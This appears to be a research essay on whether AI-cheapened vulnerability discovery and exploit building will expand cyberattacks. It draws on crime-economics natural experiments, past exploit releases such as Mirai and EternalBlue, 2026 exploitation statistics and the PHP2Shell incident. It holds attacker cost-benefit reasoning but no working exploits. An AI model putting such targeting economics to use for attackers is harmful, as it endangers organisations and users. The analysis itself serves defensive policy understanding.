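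The researchers expected falling prices to eventually make such attacks profitable. They also thought that models were not yet good at finding new vulnerabilities in popular software, so AI would mainly expose obscure software. That second view is out of date, because by 2026 models were finding serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If exploits become cheaper for all software, popular products will still offer more victims per exploit, so a group with limited staff still has reason to start with them.

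### A hundred times as many products

The number of products that become worth attacking can be a poor measure of the number of people at risk. Suppose an attacker expects to make an average of $1 per exposed user, counting the many who pay nothing and subtracting the other costs of the attack. An exploit that costs $50,000 breaks even at 50,000 exposed users. If its cost falls to $500, it breaks even at 500.

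How many products this adds depends on how users are spread across software. A simple assumption is that the number of products with at least *N* users is proportional to 1/*N*. If the largest product has 500 million users, the second largest has 250 million and the tenth has 50 million. About 10,000 products have at least 50,000 users and about a million have at least 500, so the cheaper exploit makes a hundred times as many products worth attacking.

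The first 10,000 products have about 4.9 billion users in total, counting a person once for each product they use. The full million have about 7.2 billion. The number of exposed users rises by only 47% because the 990,000 new products average about 2,300 users each. Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of products adds about 1.15 billion users, and going from 10,000 products to a million takes two such increases.

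Writing an exploit for every product worth attacking would cost $500 million in both cases, whether that means 10,000 exploits at $50,000 each or a million at $500 each. The elasticity of demand for exploits in this example is therefore exactly one, which is the threshold for a Jevons effect.

The result depends heavily on how much of the world's software use is in small products. The table varies this assumption while keeping the fall in cost the same and the largest product at 500 million users.

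| Number of products with more than *N* users is proportional to | Products worth attacking | Exposed users |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*N*^0.8 (use concentrated in large products) | 40 times as many | 1.1 times as many |
| 1/*N* | 100 times | 1.5 times |
| 1/*N*^1.2 (more use in small products) | 250 times | 2.8 times |

An attacker also pays once per product to obtain the software, learn who uses it and adapt the attack to it. If this costs $10,000 per product and AI doesn't reduce it, the break-even point falls from 60,000 users to 10,500. In the 1/*N* case, about six times as many products are then worth attacking, and the number of exposed users rises by 18%.

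High profit per user could make a program worth attacking even if it has few users. A specialized program may have only 300 users, but if they are hospitals, each could be worth thousands of dollars to an extortionist. Such a program already justified a $50,000 exploit, so its small user base gave no protection for cheaper exploits to remove. The fall in cost matters most for products with a few hundred or a few thousand users who are each worth a modest amount.

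The number of exposed users also differs from the number of victims. Many users of an obscure product were already exposed through a popular one, and attackers still need labour to reach each victim, even with a cheaper exploit.

Software made for a single customer is an extreme case. Schneier expects AI to produce a lot of it, and points out that outsiders are less likely to exploit it because they generally can't get the code to analyse. But some of it will run on networks for years, and attackers can download any code its makers upload to shared libraries. Withholding only the source code offers less protection. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues that AI agents can analyse a program from the compiled version that customers receive.

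### Organizations that relied on not being worth attacking

This reasoning applies to organizations as well as products. Murphy and Stone argued in 2025 that many companies neglect security because they expect attackers not to bother with them. They call these companies trailing-edge organizations, and cite a UK government survey in which only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Most such companies went without a serious attack, so their managers had no reason to spend more on security the next year. If AI lowers the cost of an attack, companies that were unprofitable to attack become profitable targets before they have improved their defences.

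*Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* (2025), by David Manheim, calls such targets "secure-by-apathy" and extends the idea to household devices and personal accounts. Ptacek gives a different reason for the neglect. Routers and printers in regional banks and hospitals were often worth attacking, but the best exploit developers could earn more money and status from browser exploits. A shortage of expert attention protected the smaller targets, and AI agents can supply that attention to every target at once. This version of the argument holds even if obscure targets were profitable, as long as experts had more profitable things to do.

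By early 2026 a stronger version of the argument had reached the business press. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) concluded that "every exposed system becomes worth testing" once an AI agent can probe it for a few dollars. This holds only if attackers can make enough money from the rare successes to cover the cost of all the attempts. The research behind the article found that costs doubled in more realistic conditions, which could be enough to make some attacks unprofitable. For example, a $5 attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 payoff returns $10 on average, so doubling its cost to $10 removes the entire gain.

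A serious problem for the argument is that attackers could already easily break into weak organizations with an n-day or a stolen password, so cheaper discovery alone would do little to make those organizations more exposed. Saxe's doubts about the importance of vulnerability research seem especially strong here, and Murphy and Stone themselves think skilled labour was the limit on attacks. Their prediction therefore depends mostly on AI doing the work of running attacks.

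Even if AI replaces some of that labour, another step may become the limit. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* suggests that attackers could then run short of new targets or of skilled people to exploit stolen passwords.

Attackers may also have held back for reasons other than profit. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* attributes the rarity of attacks on infrastructure more to attackers' restraint than to good security. Murphy and Stone consider whether criminals limit the damage they cause so that governments won't have to respond. They doubt that this restraint would last, because it is harder to maintain among many attackers than among a few, and because attackers can't predict the damage. The group accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it hadn't meant to cause shortages. Fear of governments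 could plausibly explain why power grids and pipelines have been safe, but it is a much less plausible protection for a small manufacturer or a dental practice, because no government would treat an attempt to extort one as a crisis.

There is some evidence that criminals' incentives are changing. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that researchers saw three barriers to criminals' use of AI starting to fall: restricted access, high cost and little incentive to change tactics. Models that anyone can download were approaching the abilities of leading companies' models, and underground markets were selling AI hacking services. This makes wider targeting more likely, but the researchers described what attackers could obtain and were getting used to, and didn't show that attackers had started targeting organizations they used to ignore.

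A company might also rationally keep neglecting security if an occasional breach costs it less than prevention. Murphy and Stone reply that the company doesn't bear the whole loss, and that repairs take too long to put off until after an attack. The credit-reporting company Equifax had known for years from its own audit that it was bad at installing security fixes. In 2017 it left a forgotten application without a fix that had been available for two months, and intruders took records on about 148 million Americans, most of whom had no say in how much Equifax spent on security.

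## What happened when a crime became easier or better paid

The calculations so far have relied on an assumption about how strongly attackers respond to a change in cost. Measurements of this response are scarce for cybercrime, but economists have good ones for theft. They come from natural experiments, in which an outside event makes one group of targets easier, harder or more profitable to steal from and doesn't affect a similar group. The second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the event.

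### Cars that became harder to steal

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its own key. The European Union required one in every new car sold from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared cars built before and after their makers fitted the device as standard, using Dutch records of car thefts from 1995 to 2008. The study followed 24 models and allowed for each car's age and the year of the theft.

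By their estimate, the device reduced a car's risk of theft by about 51%. They report the reduction as 72%, which is a difference in logarithms. The raw theft rates agree with the 51% figure, at 1.9 per thousand cars with the device and 3.9 per thousand without it.

Part of the gap arose because some thieves switched to older cars. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can make a security measure look much more effective than it is. Suppose thieves take 500 new cars and 500 old ones a year. A security device halves thefts of new cars to 250, but some thieves switch to old cars, and thefts of those rise to 650. New cars are 62% less likely to be stolen than old ones, yet total thefts have fallen by only 10%, from 1,000 to 900.

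In the Dutch data, thefts of older cars rose by about 30%, though the estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard put the net reduction at 46%, or about 37% as an ordinary percentage. The published version, *The engine immobiliser*, gives 40%. The researchers found no sign that thieves had moved to motorcycles, and as owners scrapped their old cars, thieves had fewer easy targets to switch to.

The device worked about twice as well on the cheapest cars as on the others. For the most expensive class in the sample, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators told the researchers that cheap cars attracted joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out, while professionals stole cars to sell. This suggests that a lack of skill limited casual thieves but not professionals, who could find another way to get the car. Thieves needed about ten years to learn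 how to defeat the device itself.

Carmakers were also improving other security features in the same years, which is the main reason to doubt the result. But those features spread more gradually, and the result barely changed when the researchers looked only at cars built closer to the switch. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime-prevention programmes, also rates immobilisers in Australia as effective.

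### Cars that became easier to steal

The United States had no such requirement. Immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 model lines, compared with 96% of other makers', according to *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group. Some of the vulnerable cars dated from 2011, so the weakness had existed for about ten years before exploiting it became a craze among Milwaukee teenagers in 2021. That year, theft losses for the two makes in Wisconsin rose to more than thirty times their 2019 level.

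In June 2022, videos of the Milwaukee thefts suddenly became popular across the country. *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) compared thefts of Hyundais and Kias with thefts of other makes in 60 cities, leaving out Milwaukee and two other cities where thieves already knew the trick. Over the next 15 months, thefts of the two makes rose by about 650% relative to the others, from around 10 a month in the average city to 75. That is some 64,000 extra thefts.

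Rollins also compared cities whose residents had many Facebook friends in Milwaukee with cities whose residents had few, because the videos probably reached more people in the well-connected cities. Thefts of other makes rose by about 20% in those cities relative to the rest, perhaps because the police were overstretched, so the thieves had not simply switched from other cars. Other major types of crime did not fall, so the car thefts added to total crime.

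The new thieves seem to have been young. In the well-connected cities, arrests for vehicle theft rose by 27% among minors and 33% among people aged 18 to 25, relative to the less connected ones. Arrests did not clearly change among people aged 31 to 35, although the median age at arrest had been 31. Rollins infers that the thieves mainly wanted attention from their peers. The cars were cheap and losing value, and the extra thefts brought no clear rise in dealing in stolen property.

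Criminologists quoted by Fortune (2023) warned that arrests might exaggerate the role of teenagers, because inexperienced thieves are easier to catch. Rollins replies that this would distort the comparison only if arrests exaggerated teenagers' role more in the well-connected cities than elsewhere. This is reasonable, but police make an arrest in only about 9% of vehicle thefts, and the estimate for minors is especially noisy.

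A more serious problem is that the videos both taught people how to steal the cars and offered an audience to anyone who did, so the 650% rise can't be attributed to easier theft alone. *What the Kia-Hyundai Crime Wave Tells Us About the Long-Term Decline* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats the episode as a sign that crime had fallen because security improved, while the people willing to commit it were still there. The speed of the rise does suggest that people were already willing to steal cars, but the videos probably created some of that willingness.

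Hyundai and Kia began offering a software fix in February 2023, but in the second half of that year owners of the two makes were still filing theft claims more than eight times as often as owners of other brands, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. By December 2024 Hyundai had updated 41% of the eligible cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) found 46% fewer theft claims for updated cars of both makes than for eligible cars without the update. But vandalism claims were 50% higher, probably because thieves damaged updated cars while breaking in and then failed to start them.

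Thefts of cars without the update fell as well. Thieves may have given up on both makes once they could no longer count on success, or the craze may have passed. They do not seem to have switched to other cars in large numbers. In Columbus, Ohio, thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell from 5,316 in 2023 to about 2,300 in 2024, and thefts of other vehicles fell from 5,344 to about 3,600, according to Axios' *"Kia Boyz" thefts dissipate, but court cases linger* (2025). Nationally, thefts of the two makes fell by about 37.5% in 2024, and total vehicle thefts had their largest annual drop in four decades, as Insurance Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) reports. Spare parts had also become easier to buy legally, which made stealing cars for parts less profitable.

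### When stolen goods rise in price

Other natural experiments change the payoff of a crime but not its difficulty. Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019), in *The Changing Returns to Crime*, matched London police records of stolen property from 2002 to 2012 with the shop prices of 44 types of consumer goods. They compared each good with itself a year earlier, which removes lasting differences in how easy the goods are to steal or resell. A 10% rise in a good's relative price was associated with a 3.5% rise in thefts of it. About half of the increase came in the same month as the price rise.

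Victims might also be more likely to report a theft when the stolen item is worth more, which would inflate the estimate. The researchers checked this against a national survey that covers crimes whether or not victims told the police. In the survey, the elasticity was 0.42 for reported thefts and 0.52 for all thefts, so more frequent reporting doesn't explain the result.

Popularity is harder to rule out as an explanation. If more people buy a certain phone, its price may rise, but thieves will also find more of them to steal. Metal avoids this problem because world markets set its price, so a boom in China can make copper more expensive without putting more copper cable in London. Using world prices to isolate these outside changes, Draca and colleagues found that the elasticity of theft with respect to price was 1.49 for metals in general and 1.81 for copper.

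Foong, Machin and Sandi (2025), in *Crime and Prices*, studied a similar boom in the United States. Catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, contain platinum, palladium and rhodium. China announced stricter emission standards in 2019, and the price of palladium doubled and the price of rhodium quadrupled between the start of that year and 2021. Thefts of car parts rose and later fell with these prices. The police data do not separate converters from other parts, but insurance claims and industry reports indicate that converters accounted for most of the change.

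| Stolen goods | Elasticity of thefts to price | Thefts if the price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 44 consumer goods, London | 0.35 | 1.3 times as many |
| Fuel, London | about 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| Car parts, US national data | 0.45 to 0.89 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| All metals, London | 1.49 | 2.8 times |
| Copper, London | 1.81 | 3.5 times |

The last column assumes that the elasticity stays the same however far the price moves.

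These elasticities measure responses to payoffs, but they also suggest roughly how crime responds to cost. In Becker's model, a person who is undecided about committing a crime expects its payoff to equal its full cost, so a 1% rise in the payoff should affect the decision about as much as a 1% fall in the full cost. In the earlier example, making discovery 90% cheaper reduced the full cost of a campaign by 9%. That would raise the number of campaigns by about 3% using the elasticity for consumer goods and about 19% using the one for copper.

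Displacement also affects these elasticities. When phones become more valuable, some of the extra phone thefts are by thieves who would otherwise have stolen something else, so total theft rises by less than phone theft. Draca and colleagues calculate that price changes explain only 10% to 15% of the 35% fall in London's property crime over the decade. For converters, displacement from other crimes seems to have been small, because metal prices had no measurable effect on other types of crime.

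Copper thieves probably responded so strongly because scrap is easy to sell. Melted metal is untraceable, and dealers pay close to the world price for it. Foong and colleagues tested the importance of buyers by studying thefts of catalytic converters. After 2019, these thefts rose sharply in counties that had a scrap or used-parts dealer and hardly at all in counties that had none. Between 2021 and 2023, many states restricted what dealers could buy and how they could pay. These laws reduced thefts more in counties with dealers than in counties without them, and the difference was about 26% of the earlier level. The reduction was no larger in counties with many hybrid cars, whose converters are more valuable. The main obstacle for many would-be thieves was therefore finding a buyer, since stealing a converter was no harder in a county without a dealer.

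### Phones that were harder to resell

A kill switch makes a stolen smartphone unusable without the owner's password, which destroys most of its resale value without making it harder to snatch. Apple introduced one in September 2013. New York's attorney general reported that iPhone robberies in New York City fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014 compared with the same months of 2013, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by more than 40%. Samsung phones mostly lacked an equivalent lock at the time, so thieves appear to have switched to them. But Samsung phones were also becoming more common, and comparing two periods in one city can't separate the two explanations.

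Thieves and their buyers later adapted, some by tricking owners into giving up their passwords, and others by selling phones for parts or shipping them to countries where they still worked. London's police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, more than ten years after the first kill switch. Kill switches lowered the payoff from theft at first, but they also gave criminals a reason to build a trade in locked phones. A short study of a new defence can therefore miss much of how criminals respond to it.

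### Software tools that became free

Software has no experiment as clean as the immobiliser, but several powerful tools have suddenly become free to everyone. Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, is a free collection of working exploits. Defenders use it to test their own systems, but criminals can use it too. Comparing flaws that have a Metasploit exploit with flaws that don't is a poor way to measure its effect, because contributors tend to choose flaws that attackers already want or are already using.

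Even a free exploit for a dangerous flaw may do limited harm. In May 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows, and warned that criminals could use it for a self-spreading attack. Nearly a million vulnerable machines were reachable from the internet. Metasploit published a free, working exploit in September. By November attackers were using the flaw to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but no self-spreading attack followed. The exploit often crashed the machines it was supposed to take over, and Microsoft's warnings had given owners months to install the fix.

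Mirai had a larger effect. The program took over home cameras, routers and video recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its creators had already carried out record-breaking attacks when one of them published the source code at the end of September 2016. Three weeks later, someone used a Mirai network to attack Dyn, a company that directed internet traffic, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. In November, a Mirai variant cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany.

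The people who picked up the code had varied motives. A person who was a minor at the time later pleaded guilty over the Dyn attack, which was aimed at Sony's PlayStation gaming network. The man behind the German outage was being paid to attack a Liberian phone company and had not meant to disconnect the Germans. As with the Kia thefts, a free method attracted people who had no plan to profit from it as well as some who did. The release could add only so much harm, because the new operators were competing for the same poorly protected devices. Mirai was already growing before the release, so nobody knows how much of the later damage would have happened without it.

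The leak of EternalBlue, the National Security Agency exploit behind WannaCry, did the most damage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix, and WannaCry began four weeks later. The attackers initially demanded $300 per computer, so their takings of about $250,000 imply at most some 830 payments. Losses exceeded $4 billion, or about $16,000 for every dollar the attackers received. English hospitals and clinics alone cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

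NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid had no practical way to recover their files, and the attackers collected only about $10,000. The US government blamed the Russian military. It estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, roughly a million times what the attackers collected, which nobody could have predicted from the potential profit.

The timing strongly suggests that the leak mattered, since both attacks used an exploit that the attackers had not previously been able to get. But there is no comparison group, and NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, which let it reach some machines that had the fix. The US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea, so states were behind both attacks. They had the staff to run an operation and little fear of arrest, so the lack of a reliable exploit was plausibly the main thing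 holding them back. The BlueKeep exploit was also free, but nobody with similar resources and motives turned it into a self-spreading attack.

### When one offender can reach many victims

A car thief takes one car at a time, so thefts rise roughly in line with the number of thieves. If 1,000 thieves each steal ten cars a year, ten more thieves add 1% to the total. Even if the same elasticity held for the number of online attackers, we could predict almost nothing about harm from it, because one new attacker with a self-spreading program can reach more victims than all the others combined. An average taken from past thefts doesn't account for such an attacker.

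Displacement also works differently for self-spreading programs. A thief who steals a Kia leaves the Honda beside it alone, but a self-spreading program can attack many targets at once. Extortion groups that break into companies by hand are more like car thieves. If one company becomes harder to attack, they may attack another.

A fix that only some people install probably protects fewer people online than it does with cars. Thefts of Kias without the update fell along with thefts of updated ones, perhaps because a thief who breaks a window and fails to start the engine has wasted time and risked arrest. A program that attacks a million computers loses almost nothing when it fails on those with the fix, so the fix does little to discourage attacks on the rest. NotPetya still spread through unprotected machines six weeks after WannaCry made news worldwide.

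## Why most known vulnerabilities are never exploited

Attackers ignore most publicly known vulnerabilities. If they do so because exploits take too much work to develop, reducing that work should lead to more attacks. But some neglected vulnerabilities may be of little use to an attacker, however easy they are to exploit.

### The share that attackers use

Attackers exploit about 6% of published vulnerabilities, according to an often-cited estimate in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that contained 192,035 vulnerabilities at the end of 2022. They searched for signs of attack between July 2016 and December 2022 in the records of four organizations that run networks of sensors, some of which are decoy computers that invite attack. The sensors had recorded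 attacks on 12,243 of the vulnerabilities, or 6.4%.

Most of these sensors compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns written to recognize particular attacks, so they miss every attack on a vulnerability that has no signature. They also tend to sit where an organization's network meets the internet, so they record few of the attacks on cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. The count also excludes attacks that stopped before July 2016. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers have ever tried to exploit is therefore probably higher than 6.4%, though nobody knows by how much.

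However, the figure is a lower bound only for attempts. An attack on a decoy harms no one, and some of the recorded attempts came from researchers. Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers made a small part of the total attempts, but had no reliable way to count them.

Other estimates are lower. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) cites 2%. Pesoli and colleagues cite 1% for 2025, but that figure covers only exploitation in the year of publication.

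A lack of published exploits doesn't explain why so few known vulnerabilities are exploited. Jacobs and colleagues found public exploit code for 24,133 vulnerabilities, about twice as many as the sensors had recorded attacks on. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025. It found evidence that attackers had used about 420 of that year's vulnerabilities by the end of the year.

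Much of this code doesn't work. VulnCheck attributes a large part of the recent growth to AI-generated material, some of it useless or misleading. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers accepted only about 45% of the new entries they checked in 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But even if half the code for 2025's vulnerabilities were worthless, the rest would cover about twelve times as many vulnerabilities as attackers were known to have used.

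### Attackers who keep using what works

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that attackers avoid building new exploits while their old ones still make money. The model describes mass attackers, who want to reach many computers and don't much care whose they are. An exploit costs them a lot to build and very little to keep using. Their income from it shrinks as owners install fixes, which can take years.

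A new exploit is worth building for the extra machines it reaches. In the model, the attacker puts it off if:

*C* ÷ (*r* × *N*) > *g* × *δ* ÷ (*λ* + *δ*)

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the revenue per machine, *N* is the number of potential targets, and *g* is the extra fraction of them that the new exploit would reach. *λ* is the rate at which owners install fixes, and *δ* measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later. If the attacker already has an exploit for the same software version, *g* is zero, so any cost is a reason to wait. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version.

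Allodi and colleagues tested this on records extracted in 2013 from the antivirus company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. They compared about 2.3 million pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the later attack used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. It was more likely than not to do so when the attacks were less than about 800 days apart. Even among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploits.

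The main exception was a pair of vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers exploited both, although the model predicts that one should have been enough. The public exploit code for one was almost a copy of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to build. Attackers would not otherwise have bothered to build it, and they might add more such exploits if exploits become easier to build. Both exploits were also unreliable, so the second may have worked on machines where the first had failed.

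The model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and the data don't identify individual attackers. Self-spreading programs can keep attacking for years after their creators lose interest, which would produce the same pattern without anyone choosing to keep an old exploit. Allodi and colleagues concede that the pattern could instead come from a shortage of people able to write exploits, but they doubt it because underground markets had several competing sellers.

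### Attackers who ran out of time

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos Preview, thinks most known vulnerabilities are never exploited mainly because attackers don't have enough time. He notes that about 4,000 vulnerabilities received the highest severity rating, "critical", in 2025. That year, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added about 240 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited.

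Murphy and Stone cite earlier research in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks. At that rate, one person would need about 230 years to write exploits for all 4,000 critical vulnerabilities. If each exploit cost $2,000, roughly the cost of producing a Windows exploit with Mythos Preview, the total would be $8 million. Governments and some criminal groups could easily afford that.

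The 17-to-1 comparison is rough. CISA's catalogue is far from complete, and VulnCheck's list grew by 884 vulnerabilities in the same year. Both lists include older vulnerabilities and ones that aren't critical. Chauvin also says the comparison assumes critical vulnerabilities are good ones to exploit, which isn't always true.

The unused exploit code is a bigger problem for this explanation, because attackers who lacked only the time to write exploits should have made more use of those others had already written. A shortage of time for the rest of the attack fits the evidence better. Chauvin thinks attackers were short of labour for that work too, and that they passed over many profitable targets because they had better ones.

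### What should happen when exploits become cheap

Chauvin predicts that the distinction between vulnerabilities attackers could exploit and those they do exploit will disappear. The work-averse model similarly implies that as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, attackers lose their reason to wait and may add an exploit even if it reaches few new machines. A rise in the number of exploited vulnerabilities would therefore be consistent with both explanations.

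The work-averse model and Chauvin's explanation differ more on the number of victims. Suppose a group can already break into 10,000 computers through one vulnerability in a program. If it adds exploits for five more vulnerabilities in the same version, the number of exploited vulnerabilities rises from one to six, but the work-averse model implies that the group will reach few additional computers. If Chauvin is right, attackers had been passing over worthwhile attacks for lack of time, so AI that supplies the missing labour should also bring many new victims. Cheaper exploits alone would not, because attackers would still be short of labour.

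### Disclosures rose faster than exploitation

Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities surged in 2026. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 in June across 21 large organizations, whose highest monthly total before April was about 490. In July, those organizations published around 2,500. Epoch AI thinks some of the increase may reflect greater interest in searching for vulnerabilities, as well as better tools.

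*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, reports that exploitation grew much more slowly than the number of published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of those that attackers had exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the total number published rose by 45%. For every 100 published, VulnCheck added 1.4 to the list, compared with a peak of 2.7 in late 2023.

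These percentages imply that organizations published about 35,000 vulnerabilities in the half-year, some 11,000 more than in the previous one. The number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by only about 45. If exploitation had kept pace with disclosure, VulnCheck would have added about 650.

The numbers vary by source. CISA added 82 vulnerabilities to its catalogue in the same six months, or about 0.2% of the number published. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 21,667 disclosures and 239 vulnerabilities under active exploitation, a ratio of 1.1%. By Flashpoint's count, disclosures had risen by just 8%, so the size of the surge is also uncertain.

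Disclosures by defenders also distort the ratio. Suppose organizations publish 5,000 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 100 of them, or 2%. If defenders then use AI to find and publish another 5,000, and attackers exploit 150 of the 10,000, the share falls to 1.5% even though attackers are exploiting 50% more vulnerabilities. Attackers don't publish what they find, so their discoveries enter the CVE list only if someone else finds them or catches an attack. The 10% rise in newly exploited vulnerabilities is therefore better evidence about attackers than the fall in the ratio.

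This evidence is also early. The surge began in April, and the median vulnerability on VulnCheck's list for the half-year had been public for 80 days before the first sign of exploitation. Attackers had little time to use anything published in May or June. Garrity says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up.

Garrity also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which Garrity considers about the same as the overall rate of 1.4%. But 148 of the 495 exploited vulnerabilities counted in the overall rate had been public for more than a year, and without them the rate is at most 1%. If most of the AI-found vulnerabilities were recent, attackers may have exploited them slightly more often than others of the same age, though 14 cases are too few to be sure.

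Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its programme to secure important software, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had exploited. Attackers could have used the other findings only by discovering them independently, so the low number of exploited findings doesn't show that the rest were harmless.

### The time from disclosure to attack

Attackers also seem to be acting sooner. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives a breakdown.

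| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 vulnerabilities) | First half of 2026 (495 vulnerabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The share that attackers exploited within a month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, but fewer of those attacks came on or before the day of publication and more came after it. VulnCheck counted 80 vulnerabilities in the second row for all of 2025 and 75 for half of 2026, so the pace nearly doubled. We would expect this if AI made it easier to turn a newly published vulnerability into an exploit.

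The median is weak evidence about attackers' behavior, because a surge in publications lowers it even if attackers behave as before. When more of the known vulnerabilities are new, more of the exploited ones will be too. The share in the first row also varies from year to year. It was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the latest figure is close to that of two years earlier.

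Much of the fall in the time to attack came before AI agents could build exploits reliably, an ability that Chauvin calls "nascent" at the start of 2026. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, measured an average of 63 days from a fix to the first exploitation in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Radware's *The Exploitable Gap* reports that the average reached minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the fix. This average includes zero-days, so it can fall because attackers use more of them, even if they exploit already public vulnerabilities no faster.

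Attackers can now move very quickly once exploit code is public. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that attacks on 91% of the vulnerabilities in one group began within 48 hours. But that group contained only vulnerabilities with public exploit code and known attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how many others attackers ignored.

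### PHP2Shell

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. Both had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security companies Calif and Wiz, and then OpenAI, reported flaws in PHP between August and September. Another company, Chainguard, heard only that a PHP vulnerability was coming, and used an AI model to find the same flaws that night. Details began to leak the day before the planned release. Chainguard then shipped a fix more than six hours early, and the PHP Foundation criticized it for breaching the agreement to keep the flaws secret.

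The internet company Cloudflare recorded thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws in the ten hours before they were announced, and millions by the next day, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. Thomas Caspers of Germany's cybersecurity agency said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit".

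One research team built an exploit in less than a day. The main difficulty was making an exploit work on other people's servers. In *I want my Wednesday back*, Luitjes (2026) examined the best public exploit code and found that it had to match a server's exact software and could fail because of traffic from other visitors. Against a busy site, an attacker might need tens of thousands of attempts over several days, and the owner would probably notice. Small sites with standard settings and little protection were easier targets.

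So an exploit can exist and still have a very low probability of success. In the payoff formula *p* × *V* − *C*, an attacker needs a valuable target or very cheap attempts to make up for a low *p*. This is also why we can't infer from Chauvin's count of critical vulnerabilities how many are worth exploiting. Severity scores give great weight to the damage a successful attack could do, but success may depend on conditions that few real servers meet.

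A vulnerability that let attackers bypass the login in cPanel, a program for managing websites, had a very different outcome in April. The Hacker News (2026) reported that several groups exploited it soon after disclosure, some for extortion and others to mine cryptocurrency, and that automated attacks were coming from more than 2,000 internet addresses. The security researcher Shubham Shah argues in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please* (2026) that mass attacks follow when an exploit is easy to use and has few preconditions. Shah cites Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging tool, as an example, and considers PHP2Shell impractical for attacks on that scale.

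*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) reported the first confirmed successful PHP2Shell attacks in late October, on decoy servers. According to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026), by 28 October CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and had given US agencies until the next day to install the fixes.

The most serious known campaign was highly selective. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Dream, which believes the attacker was Chinese. The attacker narrowed about 19,000 internet-reachable firewalls to 240 targets in four countries and broke into 24. On 22 of these, the attacker only left a way to return later. The other two appeared to belong to an organization linked to the US government, and the attacker went further into its network.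 This required an exploit customized for the firewall and a second vulnerability to gain full control. An attacker this selective can put in work that a mass attacker would avoid.

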